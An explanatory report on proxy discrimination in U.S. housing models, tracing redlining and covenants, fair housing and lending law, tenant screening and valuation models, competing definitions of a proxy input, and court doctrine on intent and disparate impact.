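# Detecting proxy discrimination in AI systems: tests drawn from housing law and appraisal research

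## Housing discrimination in the United States and the models now used in housing

Proxy discrimination occurs when a rule treats people differently by race or another legally protected trait without using the trait itself, because another input stands in for it. A landlord who turns away everyone from certain ZIP codes may be applying such a rule, and so may a learned model, a program that fits its decision rule to past cases instead of following one a person wrote. American housing has an unusually long record of the problem. Lenders have used algorithmic scoring under anti-discrimination laws for most of the past fifty years, and Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, describe the lenders' compliance programmes as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice.

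### Race in deeds, maps and manuals

In the early twentieth century, housing discrimination was openly based on race. Several cities passed zoning laws that designated separate areas for white and minority residents. After the Supreme Court ruled against such laws in 1917, developers turned to racial covenants, clauses in a property's deed that barred its sale or rental to racial, religious or ethnic minorities. Neighbours enforced these covenants through lawsuits until the Court ended that enforcement in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), but writing a covenant remained legal until 1968.

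Sood and Ehrman-Solberg (2026), in *The Long Shadow of Housing Discrimination*, measured the lasting effects of the covenants in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis. They compared neighbourhoods where developers had written covenants into the deeds but where homes were built at different times relative to the 1948 ruling. Where the share of covenanted homes that predated the ruling was about 34 percentage points higher, the Black share of the population was 0.6 points lower between 1980 and 2020, a difference equal to 13 to 24 percent of the average Black share in those neighbourhoods. House values in the 2010s were 3.1 to 4.4 percent higher. Recent sale prices, which today's valuation models use as data, therefore still reflect clauses that no court has enforced since 1948.

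The federal government entered the mortgage market during the Depression through two agencies. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, bought and refinanced more than a million troubled mortgages. It then surveyed over 200 cities and, with advice from local real estate professionals, graded neighbourhoods for lending risk from A to D. Its maps showed the D areas in red. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) found that in nine of the ten largest cities, more than 95 percent of Black homeowners lived in a D area. Redlining now means denying credit or services to a place because of who lives there.

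The Federal Housing Administration, founded a year later, insured private lenders' mortgages. Its underwriting manual made race part of a scoring formula. Valuators rated each location on several weighted features, and "protection from adverse influences" carried a weight of 20, among the heaviest. For this feature, the agency's *Rating of Location* (1936) required valuators to investigate whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived in the surrounding area and predict whether they would move in. Deed restrictions could raise the rating, and the agency's list of recommended restrictions included a ban on occupancy "except by the race for which they are intended". Hills, ravines, parks and wide roads could also raise it if they kept such groups at a distance, so physical features that were themselves race-neutral could earn points for separating people by race.

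### How much the maps caused

Scholars agree that redlining happened but disagree over how much of it the HOLC's maps caused. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2019), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, compared areas on either side of the map boundaries, and cities just above and below the population size at which the HOLC drew a map. They concluded that the maps did lasting economic damage by reducing access to credit. Faber (2020), in *We Built This*, argues more broadly that the New Deal housing programmes together expanded home buying in a segregationist way and fuelled white suburbanisation.

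Fishback and colleagues reply that the boundaries followed existing differences between neighbourhoods. In 1930 census data, collected at least five years before the first map, house prices were 9 percent lower on the D side of a boundary than on the C side, and the Black share of residents was 5 percentage points higher. These gaps were also widening during the 1930s, but a boundary comparison isolates the effect of a map only if both sides would otherwise have followed the same trend. Fishback and colleagues estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in D areas. Most Black families lived deep inside neighbourhoods that met the HOLC's criteria for high risk anyway, because discrimination in work, schooling and housing had left them few other places to live.

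The timing is also evidence against the maps as the cause of lending discrimination. *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), a policy brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, draws on more than 16,000 loans in three cities. The HOLC had made 90 percent of its loans before the mapping began, and it lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers. The Federal Housing Administration largely excluded Black borrowers from its first day, using its own method. In Baltimore, it insured loans to only 25 Black households between 1935 and 1940.

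On this evidence, the Federal Housing Administration's practices probably did more harm than the HOLC's maps, though it is still unclear how large an effect the maps had on their own. The dispute matters for any audit of a model because a risk grade can correlate almost perfectly with race even when most of the correlation comes from inequalities that existed before the grading.

### Why an address reveals race

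Segregation outlasted the open rules. Demographers usually measure it with the index of dissimilarity:

D = 100 × ½ Σ |bᵢ/B − wᵢ/W|

Here bᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of Black and white residents in neighbourhood i, and B and W are the totals for the metropolitan area. The index is 0 when both groups are spread across neighbourhoods in the same proportions and 100 when no neighbourhood contains both groups. A value of 55 means that 55 percent of one group would have to move to other neighbourhoods for the two groups to be distributed in the same proportions.

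*Metropolitan Segregation* (Logan and Stults, 2021) reports a Black–white segregation index of 55 in the 2020 Census, down from 79 in the 1960s and 1970s. The typical Black metropolitan resident lives in a neighbourhood that is 41 percent Black, compared with 9 percent for the typical white resident. In the Detroit area, the average Black resident's neighbourhood is three-quarters Black. Anyone who knows an address can therefore guess its occupant's race much better than chance, and a model given the address has the same information.

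Coarser location data would not remove the problem. *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation* (2026) attributes nearly half of metropolitan segregation in 2020 to separation on a larger scale than between neighbourhoods within a city or within its suburbs, so even a town's name alone may give a model a good deal of information about race.

### Three statutes and the data they produce

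The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of housing and in other housing-related decisions. It now covers seven traits: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, familial status and disability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in all types of credit, including mortgages, and its protected traits include age and marital status. It also entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons for the decision.

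Two legal concepts, disparate treatment and disparate impact, recur under both statutes. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, openly or through a stand-in for it. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected class (a group that shares such a trait) without justification, whatever the intent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, recently removed disparate impact from its regulation under the credit act, but Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the act itself to include it.

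The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to report individual mortgage applications and their outcomes, though it does not itself ban discrimination. Regulators publish the records in a form that protects applicants' privacy. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC, 2026) reports that 4,782 institutions submitted data for 2025. No comparable public file exists for rentals, which is one reason so much research on housing discrimination concerns mortgages.

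The raw gaps in these records are large. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, compiled two decades of them in NCLC's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race Ethnicity Sex and National Origin* (2025):

| Year | White denial rate | Black denial rate | Hispanic denial rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | 20.1% | 36.5% | 26.0% |
| 2008 | 26.6% | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| 2021 | 11.0% | 21.7% | 16.8% |
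| 2024 | 14.0% | 27.4% | 20.1% |

Denial rates rose and fell with the credit cycle, but lenders turned down Black applicants about 1.8 times as often as white applicants in 2004 and almost twice as often in 2024. These figures don't adjust for income or debt. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of over 30 million home purchase applications from 2018 to 2024, adjusts for applicants' finances and for the lender, and still finds Black applicants 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied. The recorded finances don't explain this disparity, but the disparity alone doesn't prove discrimination. Denial rates also leave out people who drop out before a lender decides. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, found Black borrowers 41 percent more likely than white borrowers to have an incomplete application.

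The National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) counts 20,805 fair housing complaints in 2025, more than 55 percent of them about disability. The count covers only private fair housing groups and the Justice Department, because the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) declined to share its figures. Complaints are also a poor guide to what models do, because a tenant may notice a hostile landlord but has little way of noticing that a formula weighed an old debt too heavily.

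### The parts of a scoring model

Suppose a screening company has records of 20,000 past tenancies. Each record includes the tenant's income, debts, credit history and eviction record at the time of application, which are the *features*. It also includes whether the tenant fell two months behind on rent within a year, which is the *target* the model learns to predict. A fitting procedure searches for the combination of features that best predicts the target in these records. The model then estimates the risk for a new applicant, say 10 percent.

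The company may convert the risk into a *score*. If it subtracts the risk from 100, this applicant scores 90. The landlord chooses a *cut-off*, perhaps 80, and rejects everyone below it. Moving the cut-off changes which applicants the landlord rejects, even if the model stays the same.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and actual rates. Among tenants to whom a model assigns a 10 percent risk of falling behind on rent, 10 percent should fall behind. A model can be calibrated overall but not within each group. For example, a model might assign a 10 percent risk to 1,000 tenants, 800 from one group and 200 from another. If 64 of the first group and 36 of the second fall behind, the total is 100, as predicted. But the actual rates are 8 percent in the first group and 18 percent in the second, so the model overstates the risk for the larger group and understates it for the smaller.

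In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman, applied for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts, and was rejected because her score from the company SafeRent was below the landlord's minimum. According to *A Home for Digital Equity*, a law review article on tenant screening, her landlord references showed sixteen years of on-time rent payments. Louis and a second applicant sued, alleging that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to housing but ignored the housing vouchers that would have covered part of their rent. They objected to the choice of features, but the rejection also depended on the cut-off.

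### Where models decide or advise today

Among the uses of models in housing, tenant screening is the one in which a score comes closest to deciding the outcome. Screening companies assemble credit, criminal, employment and eviction records, and some use machine learning to turn them into a score or a recommendation, according to *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The records are often wrong. Of about 26,700 complaints about screening that the CFPB received between January 2019 and September 2022, about 17,200 concerned inaccurate information. HUD issued guidance in 2024 on how the Fair Housing Act applies to screening with AI, but had removed it from its website by February 2025. HUD told GAO that the guidance was under review but remained in effect.

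Mortgage underwriting is also automated, but machine learning plays a limited part in it. Most lenders run applications through systems built by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. GAO's *Property Technology for Homebuying* (2025) found that these systems did not use AI to decide whether a loan was eligible for purchase, although some of their inputs came from machine learning, which Freddie Mac has used since 2023 to summarise credit information. The lender still makes the final decision, and GAO found that few lenders used AI to make it. Some lenders have their own models for approving and pricing loans, and the lenders Black and colleagues interviewed considered such models among the riskiest for discrimination. Automation can also widen access to loans. Freddie Mac told GAO that adding alternative credit variables in 2023 had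 raised acceptance rates, particularly for Black borrowers.

Machine learning has advanced further in valuation. An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates a home's value from data, without an appraiser's visit. Freddie Mac added machine learning to its model in 2018, and Fannie Mae did so in 2020. Both use their models to decide when a lender may skip the traditional appraisal, and about 10 to 15 percent of the new purchase loans they receive have qualified. Lenders also use AVMs to check appraisers' work, and property websites show the estimates to buyers. An AVM does not use the race of the buyer or seller, but it learns from past prices, which may already reflect discrimination, though this is disputed.

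Public evidence on insurance is more limited. Insurers can use models to set premiums and choose which homes to cover, and the National Fair Housing Alliance includes property insurance in its account of AI adoption in 2025.

Advertising comes before all of these decisions. Nearly all homebuyers search online, and platforms use algorithms to choose which listings and advertisements each person sees. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleging that its system for delivering housing advertisements considered traits such as race, religion and sex. Meta settled and agreed to build a new system to reduce the disparities. People who never see an advertisement seldom know what they missed, and because they do not apply, a lender's or landlord's approval rates do not include them.

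## What makes an input a proxy

In statistics, a proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that cannot be observed. Sloan and Warner (2019) use the word in this neutral sense in *The Proxy Problem*, where they explain that developers rely on proxies when the trait they care about is impossible or too expensive to observe. A credit score, for example, is a proxy for future reliability. In discrimination law, a proxy stands in for a protected trait, and one input can be a proxy in both senses. The employer in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) required a high-school diploma as a sign of competence, but the diploma had little to do with competence in the jobs concerned, and the requirement shut out Black employees.

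Almost everything in a loan file correlates with race to some degree, so correlation alone does not make an input a proxy. Competing definitions are based on why the input is used, where its predictive power comes from, how well it reveals group membership, or how it affects decisions. A small hypothetical lending market shows where these definitions give different results.

### Two ZIP codes

Suppose that 20 percent of borrowers in group A default and 10 percent of those in group B do, whatever their ZIP code. ZIP 1 is 80 percent A, ZIP 2 is 20 percent A, and the two have equal populations. A lender deletes group from its data and fits a model to ZIP code. The best the model can do is predict the average for each ZIP:

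ZIP 1: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

ZIP 2: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%

| Applicant | Actual risk | Predicted risk | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A in ZIP 1 | 20% | 18% | −2 points |
| A in ZIP 2 | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| B in ZIP 1 | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| B in ZIP 2 | 10% | 12% | +2 points |

The lender overcharges a B applicant in ZIP 1 for risk because of who the neighbours are. A calibration check by ZIP code would not reveal the error, because 18 percent of borrowers in ZIP 1 do default.

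Economists call this omitted variable bias. When a model leaves out something that affects the outcome, any included input that correlates with it absorbs part of its effect. In this case:

weight on ZIP 1 = ZIP's own effect + (effect of group × difference in A's share) = 0 + (10 × 0.6) = 6 points

ZIP code has no effect of its own, so the six-point difference in risk between the two ZIP codes comes entirely from group membership. The bias would disappear if group A's share were the same in both ZIP codes or if the two groups had the same default rate. Deleting the group variable changes neither the shares nor the default rates. The model still assigns group A an average risk of 16.8 percent and group B 13.2 percent, so 3.6 points of the original 10-point gap remain.

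Whom this harms depends on the standard. Group A pays too little on average and group B too much if prices should match actual risk. But if group should not affect the price at all, everyone should get 15 percent, and group A pays too much. Anti-discrimination law is closer to the second standard, but an auditor who checks only whether predictions are accurate applies the first.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found errors of the first kind in data on about 80,000 personal loans from an online lending platform. They trained a model on the platform's own inputs, without race or gender. The model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women, and adding race and gender corrected both errors.

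### Motive

Under the oldest definition, an input is a proxy when someone chooses it because it tracks a protected trait. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives redlining as the classic case. After legislators barred them from considering race, many banks and insurers instead refused to serve mostly Black areas.

In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a worker whose pension was close to vesting. The Supreme Court held that firing someone over a pension was not in itself age discrimination, because years of service are distinct from age even though they rise with it. The case would have been different if the company had targeted workers by pension status on the assumption that they were older.

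Under this definition, the lender with two ZIP codes does not use a proxy, because nobody chose ZIP code for its link with group membership. The definition therefore has a serious gap when a fitting procedure selects the inputs. Prince and Schwarcz allow that a firm may show intent if it keeps using a model it knows discriminates, but this does not cover a firm that never checks.

### The source of predictive power

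Another definition counts an input as a proxy, regardless of motive, if it predicts the target only through its association with a demographic group. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, attributes this definition to the Federal Reserve. An auditor can check whether an input meets it by refitting the model within a single group, or with group included as a control. In the two-ZIP example, ZIP code then predicts nothing, so it is a proxy.

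The word "only" can change whether an input counts as a proxy. Suppose floods in ZIP 1 add four points to the default risk of both groups. The model without group now predicts 22 percent in ZIP 1 and 12 percent in ZIP 2. Four points of the 10-point difference come from floods, and six still come from group. ZIP code now predicts default within each group, so on a strict reading it is no longer a proxy, although it carries exactly as much group information into the price as before.

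The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) used a broader concept that avoids this problem. An input has a "differential effect" if its weight would change in a "demographically neutral environment", such as a model that controls for race. In the example with floods, the weight on ZIP 1 falls from ten points to four once the model controls for group, so ZIP code has a differential effect.

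Sharma objects that the strict definition ties proxy status to one target and ignores how much the input reveals about group membership overall. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lender that funded the paper and has patents pending on the paper's methods. Tying proxy status to a target is inconvenient for a lender that wants a single approved list of inputs, but it seems right in principle. ZIP code could stand in for race in a model that predicts default and still measure something real in a model that predicts flood damage.

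Prince and Schwarcz also consider why an input is predictive, but they require only that it be useful at least in part because of its disparate impact on a protected class. They imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because it would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer knew each customer's genes. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race.

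They argue that learned models find such proxies without anyone's help. A fitting procedure rewards any input that improves prediction, so if a forbidden trait is predictive and no permitted data capture the same information, the procedure will favour inputs that help recover the trait. Removing the obvious stand-ins leads it to less obvious ones. How serious this is depends on why the trait is predictive:

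- In *causal* proxy discrimination, the trait itself produces the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is the clearest case, and a model denied genetic tests could use visits to a support group's website.
- In *opaque* proxy discrimination, the trait tracks something that nobody can measure well. Young women make fewer car insurance claims than young men partly because they drive more carefully, and insurers have had little direct data on care.
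- In *indirect* proxy discrimination, the trait tracks something measurable that the data happen to leave out. An employer that needs tall staff but has no record of height may end up with a model that infers applicants' sex.

Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination virtually inevitable in the causal and opaque cases, but merely possible in the indirect one. Much of the link between race and mortgage default is probably indirect. If group A defaults more often because its members have less in savings, a model with good savings data gains little accuracy from ZIP code, and the B applicant in ZIP 1 gets a fairer price. "Inevitable" therefore describes health insurance better than lending. Some of the link would remain opaque even with savings data, since a lender can record a bank balance more easily than the chance that relatives would help in an emergency.

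### Association and influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the model for any step whose result is strongly associated with the protected trait and also influences the output. They measure association as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where X is the result of the step, Z is the protected trait and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The measure is 0 when X and Z are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when the result of the step for one person is swapped for that of another person drawn at random. A step counts as proxy use if both numbers reach thresholds that the auditor sets.

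If the two-ZIP lender rejects everyone with a predicted risk above 15 percent, it rejects all of ZIP 1 and accepts all of ZIP 2. The association between ZIP and group is about 0.16, and the influence is 0.5. Both numbers are the same in the version with floods, so the measure does not distinguish a ZIP code that reflects flood damage from one that reflects only group. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether a particular use is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity.

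For an input to be a proxy for a protected trait, the two must predict each other. A full ZIP code may predict race well, but race does not predict which of thousands of ZIP codes a person lives in, so the full ZIP code is not a strong proxy. A step that sorts ZIP codes into mostly Black and mostly white ones is a strong proxy. Without this condition, the definition would cover nearly every learned model, because a model with enough inputs can predict any protected trait.

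Looking inside a model can reveal a proxy that someone has deliberately concealed. For example, a bank might use ZIP codes to pick out white applicants, but also offer loans to people who have shown little interest in one and would probably decline. The offers would then show no association with race, so comparing offer rates would not reveal the discrimination, even though the program still contains the step that sorts people by race. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson adapt the definition to linear regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. Both versions require access to the model itself, and the 2017 method can miss a large number of weak proxies that have a strong influence only in combination.

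In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction between *proxy capacity* and *proxy use*. Proxy capacity is how well a protected trait can be recovered from an input, and proxy use is whether the input affects the prediction. A photograph of a face can reveal skin colour, but a system that processes photographs does not necessarily use that information. Upstart, a lender, argues in *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* for screening inputs separately from the model, because a later version may learn to use a proxy that the current one ignores.

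Weerts and colleagues also separate *simple* proxies, which are single inputs, from *complex* proxies, which are inputs that reveal a trait only in combination. Suppose a boys' school began admitting girls in a certain year. Neither attendance nor age alone reveals much about a person's sex, but a former pupil above a certain age must be male. Credit data may also contain complex proxies. In the Federal Reserve's model, no single input had a correlation above 0.1 with race, yet the average score of Black individuals was 28.3 points below that of non-Hispanic white individuals on a 100-point scale. A review that tests inputs one at a time can miss a complex proxy.

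None of these definitions specifies how strongly a proxy must be linked to the protected trait. British courts, whose case law Weerts and colleagues use to interpret European rules, find direct discrimination only if everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected trait. A swimming pool's policy of free entry at the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, met this test because the only people aged 60 to 64 who had to pay were men. A ZIP code would almost never meet it. American law has no agreed figure, and the law review article *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers develop caps on permissible proxy power over time.

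### Keeping the input and removing the group effect

A lender that deletes a partial proxy also loses the legitimate information it carries. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose that the lender instead fit the model with group included, so that ZIP code is weighted only for what it predicts apart from group. The lender then scores every applicant using the same average value for group.

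In the original example, everyone's predicted risk becomes 15 percent. With floods, the prediction is 19 percent in ZIP 1 and 15 percent in ZIP 2, which keeps the four-point effect of floods and removes the six-point effect of group. Deleting ZIP code would have given everyone 17 percent and lost the flood information. The method is somewhat less accurate than a model that lets ZIP code act as a proxy, because the groups' actual risks differ. It also works less well on many learned models, because fitting can spread the effect of group across several correlated inputs, and averaging the group variable then removes only part of it.

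A challenger could call this method disparate treatment because the lender must use race to set the model's weights, even though no applicant's score depends on that applicant's own race. Sharma, who proposes a different adjustment that also uses group data only during development, concedes that it is not settled whether the law permits such methods. The law is clearer about using race in the predictions themselves, which Coots and colleagues say would violate fair lending law, even though it would have corrected the errors they found. Outside mortgages, lenders would also have to estimate race, because they generally may not ask applicants for it.

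### Five housing inputs

**ZIP code** is the strongest candidate for a proxy because of residential segregation and the history of redlining. But it can also carry information about floods, local job losses or falling prices, so in a real model it is likely to be a partial proxy, which the strict Federal Reserve definition would not cover. Lawmakers have sometimes avoided the problem by restricting the input. Ruan notes in *Anonymous Loan Applications and Racial Disparities* that the Fair Housing Act forbids lenders from using a neighbourhood's racial composition and that California's Proposition 103 excludes ZIP codes from the variables permitted in insurance pricing.

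Credit scores differ clearly between racial groups, but the weak correlations the Federal Reserve found suggest that the individual inputs have little room to act as proxies for race. The evidence of a proxy for age is stronger. When the Federal Reserve dropped the average age of a person's accounts from its model for people with clean credit files, the mean score rose by 5.4 points for those under 30 and by 6.7 points for recent immigrants. Sharma reports that lenders nonetheless treat credit scores as an acceptable input under disparate treatment law. Lenders use the score to predict repayment of debt, so the case for accepting it is weaker in tenant screening, where the target is rent.

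**Criminal records** can be only weakly associated with group membership and still produce a large disparity when a landlord screens for them. If two groups are of equal size, and 10 percent of one and 4 percent of the other have a record, a landlord who refuses everyone with a record rejects the first group two and a half times as often. Yet the association between record and group, on Datta and colleagues' measure, is below 0.01, because most people in both groups have no record. Under the Federal Reserve's definition, whether a record is a proxy depends on whether it predicts missed rent within each group. Disparate impact is usually a better objection to the ban than proxy discrimination, unless the landlord adopted the ban to keep one group out.

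**Eviction filings** reflect the conduct of landlords as well as tenants, since a filing shows only that a landlord went to court. If landlords sue one group sooner than another over the same arrears, filings carry information about group that is unrelated to willingness to pay. Controlling for group may not reveal this. If the model's target is future filings, past filings may predict them within every group, because landlords who sue readily keep doing so. The problem then lies partly in the target, as it also does in models trained on home prices.

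Housing vouchers are a harder case because the complaint may be that a model leaves them out, as it was in Mary Louis's suit against SafeRent. A definition that applies to each input separately doesn't cover a missing input. Omitted variable bias explains the harm. A low income indicates less risk when a public agency pays much of the rent, so a model that omits the voucher can assign its holder the same risk as an unsubsidised tenant with the same income. If most voucher holders in a city belong to one protected class, most of the error falls on that class. Adding the voucher would correct the error, but the landlord could then use that input to reject voucher holders.

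### When prediction justifies a correlated input

Lenders have a good argument for using many inputs that correlate with group membership. In a presentation on lending discrimination, Morse (2018) describes it as legitimate to score applicants on variables that bear directly on repayment, such as income, wealth, debt and credit score. Groups differ in these variables partly because of past discrimination, but a lender that ignored them would make loans that people cannot repay. Coots and colleagues write that creditworthiness is the only business objective courts have accepted as justifying disparities in lending outcomes. Lenders can also point out that a ban on every correlated input would leave them with almost no data.

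Prince and Schwarcz reply that accuracy cannot be a complete defence. A law that forbids using a trait even where it is predictive rules out some accurate predictions, and a proxy brings back the outcome the law was meant to prevent. Group averages are also unfair to individuals, because the B applicant in ZIP 1 gains nothing from the ZIP's average being correct.

The reply is strongest against inputs that stop predicting the outcome once the model controls for group, and weakest against those that keep their full weight and are obviously connected to paying a debt or the rent. On the evidence above, income and debt seem largely legitimate, and ZIP code much less so. Most inputs probably fall in between, and their weight can in principle be divided into a legitimate part and a proxy part, like the four points for floods and the six for group. Even an input with no proxy effect can produce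 a large disparity, and where disparate impact law applies, a lender may still have to give it up if another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm.

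## What the law requires a challenger to prove

American housing law has no separate claim for proxy discrimination. Someone who believes that a model used a proxy must sue for disparate treatment, disparate impact or both. A treatment claim depends on why the defendant acted, while an impact claim depends on what a practice did, whether the defendant had a good reason for it, and whether something less harmful would have worked. An impact claim usually suits a learned model better, because the procedure that fits the model has no motives. The federal government has been trying to eliminate impact claims since April 2025.

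### Evidence of intent

To prove a violation of the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, a challenger must show a discriminatory purpose, though it need not be the only purpose. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). In the early 1970s a developer planned 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes in Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb of about 64,000 people, of whom 27 were Black. The village refused to rezone the site. The Court let the refusal stand because a disproportionate effect on Black families did not by itself violate equal protection.

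Officials seldom announce such a purpose, so the Court listed circumstantial evidence that can reveal it:

- the size of the disparity, which is seldom enough on its own
- the history behind the decision, especially earlier discriminatory acts
- the sequence of events that led up to it
- departures from the usual procedure
- a result that the decision-maker's usual criteria would not have produced
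- minutes, reports and statements from the time.

Most of this evidence is in a company's records, not its model. They might show that a lender added ZIP code to its model just after applications from Black neighbourhoods rose, skipped its normal validation, or kept the input although it barely improved accuracy. If the challenger proves that race was a motive, the defendant can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

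*Arlington Heights* was a constitutional case, but courts use the same factors for intent claims under the Fair Housing Act. They also accept a simpler form of proof borrowed from employment law. A qualified applicant shows that a landlord turned them down and kept the unit available. The landlord then gives a reason, and the applicant tries to show that it is a pretext. An automated score makes pretext harder to show because it gives the landlord a ready reason that applies to everyone. The applicant then needs evidence that the landlord overrode the score for some people or chose it for a discriminatory purpose.

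### When using a proxy counts as intent

Proving intent to discriminate requires more than showing that lawmakers knew a rule would harm a group. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil service jobs when more than 98 percent of its veterans were men. The legislature knew the preference would favour men, but the Supreme Court upheld it because a challenger must show that the legislature acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

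*Feeney* makes it hard to treat continued use of a biased model as intentional discrimination. If a lender learns that using ZIP code raises denials for Black applicants but keeps using it because it predicts default, the lender can say it acted in spite of that effect rather than because of it. An internal report on the disparity would show only that the lender knew. The inference of intent is stronger if the lender also rejected, without explanation, an equally accurate model that reduced the disparity at no extra cost.

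Sometimes the proxy itself is enough to suggest intent. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), the Court accepted that some activities are so closely tied to one group that singling them out implies an intent to target the group, giving the example "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." Few inputs in a loan file are tied that closely to a protected class, but a variable that a developer built to mark mostly Black neighbourhoods might be, even if its name refers only to geography.

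A lender that chose ZIP code to keep out group A would be discriminating intentionally, even if ZIP code predicts default well. The lender in the two-ZIP example had no such aim, so an intent claim against it would probably fail. Most harmful proxies in learned models are also likely to arise without discriminatory intent, so challenging them usually requires a disparate impact claim.

### How impact liability came to housing

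Disparate impact entered American law through employment cases. The workers in *Griggs* won even though they did not contest the finding that their employer had no racial purpose in adopting its diploma rule and two intelligence tests. They won because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the employment discrimination law, also covered the consequences of a practice, and the company could not show that its requirements were related to job performance.

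The *Arlington Heights* dispute helped bring liability for discriminatory effects into housing law. As *Illinois Issues* reported in 1977, the Supreme Court sent the developer's Fair Housing Act claim back to the appeals court. That court decided that the Act could, in some circumstances, prohibit actions with a discriminatory effect even without proof of intent.

In *Huntington Branch, NAACP v. Town of Huntington* (1988), a Long Island town allowed private apartment buildings only in an urban renewal area where many residents belonged to minorities, which blocked a subsidised project in a white neighbourhood. The trial judge noted that more white than Black families needed such housing, but the appeals court held that the proportion of families in need was the right comparison. About 24 percent of the town's Black families needed subsidised housing, compared with 7 percent of all families,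 so the restriction fell disproportionately on Black families. An audit of a model must likewise compare each group's rejection rate, because the number of rejected applicants mostly reflects how many people from each group applied.

### The Supreme Court's decision in 2015

By 1988, all nine federal appeals courts that had considered the question had accepted impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court settled the question in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. A Dallas non-profit alleged that the Texas agency that distributed federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing had approved too many credits in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The agency had approved credits for 49.7 percent of proposed units in areas less than 10 percent white, but only 37.4 percent in areas at least 90 percent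 white.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Act permits impact claims. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied partly on the Act's wording, which makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. Kennedy read the quoted words as referring to the result of an action, like similar wording in the employment laws. His other main argument was that Congress knew how the appeals courts had read the Act when it amended the law in 1988, and left the relevant wording unchanged.

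Congress also added three exemptions in 1988, which Kennedy thought would have been pointless if the Act covered only intent. They let landlords exclude people convicted of making or distributing illegal drugs, allow reasonable limits on the number of occupants, and let appraisers consider factors other than the protected traits. A screening model that rejects people for any criminal record goes well beyond the drug exemption. The appraisal exemption could matter more for AVMs, because a company might argue that its model counts as an appraiser and uses only factors other than the protected traits. A challenger could reply that a proxy for race doesn't qualify as a factor other than race.

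Kennedy also set limits on impact claims. A racial disparity alone does not establish liability. The challenger must identify a policy that caused it, a requirement Kennedy called "robust causality". Defendants must be allowed to explain the interests their policies serve. The law should remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", in the words of *Griggs*, and leave valid policies in place. Kennedy feared that without these limits, companies and agencies would adopt racial quotas to protect themselves from suits. Courts that find a violation should concentrate on ending the practice and prefer race-neutral remedies.

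Justice Samuel Alito wrote the main dissent, which three other justices joined. He argued that an action taken "because of" race is one for which race is a reason, so the Act requires intent. He also argued that Congress had not endorsed the appeals courts' view in 1988. To illustrate the danger of impact liability, he cited a suit by landlords in St. Paul, Minnesota, who said that the city's enforcement of its housing code reduced the supply of homes for minority tenants. The majority replied that the appeals court had let that suit proceed before the Supreme Court announced its safeguards. Justice Clarence Thomas added that *Griggs* itself was wrong. He argued that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, had created impact liability although Congress had prohibited only intentional discrimination.

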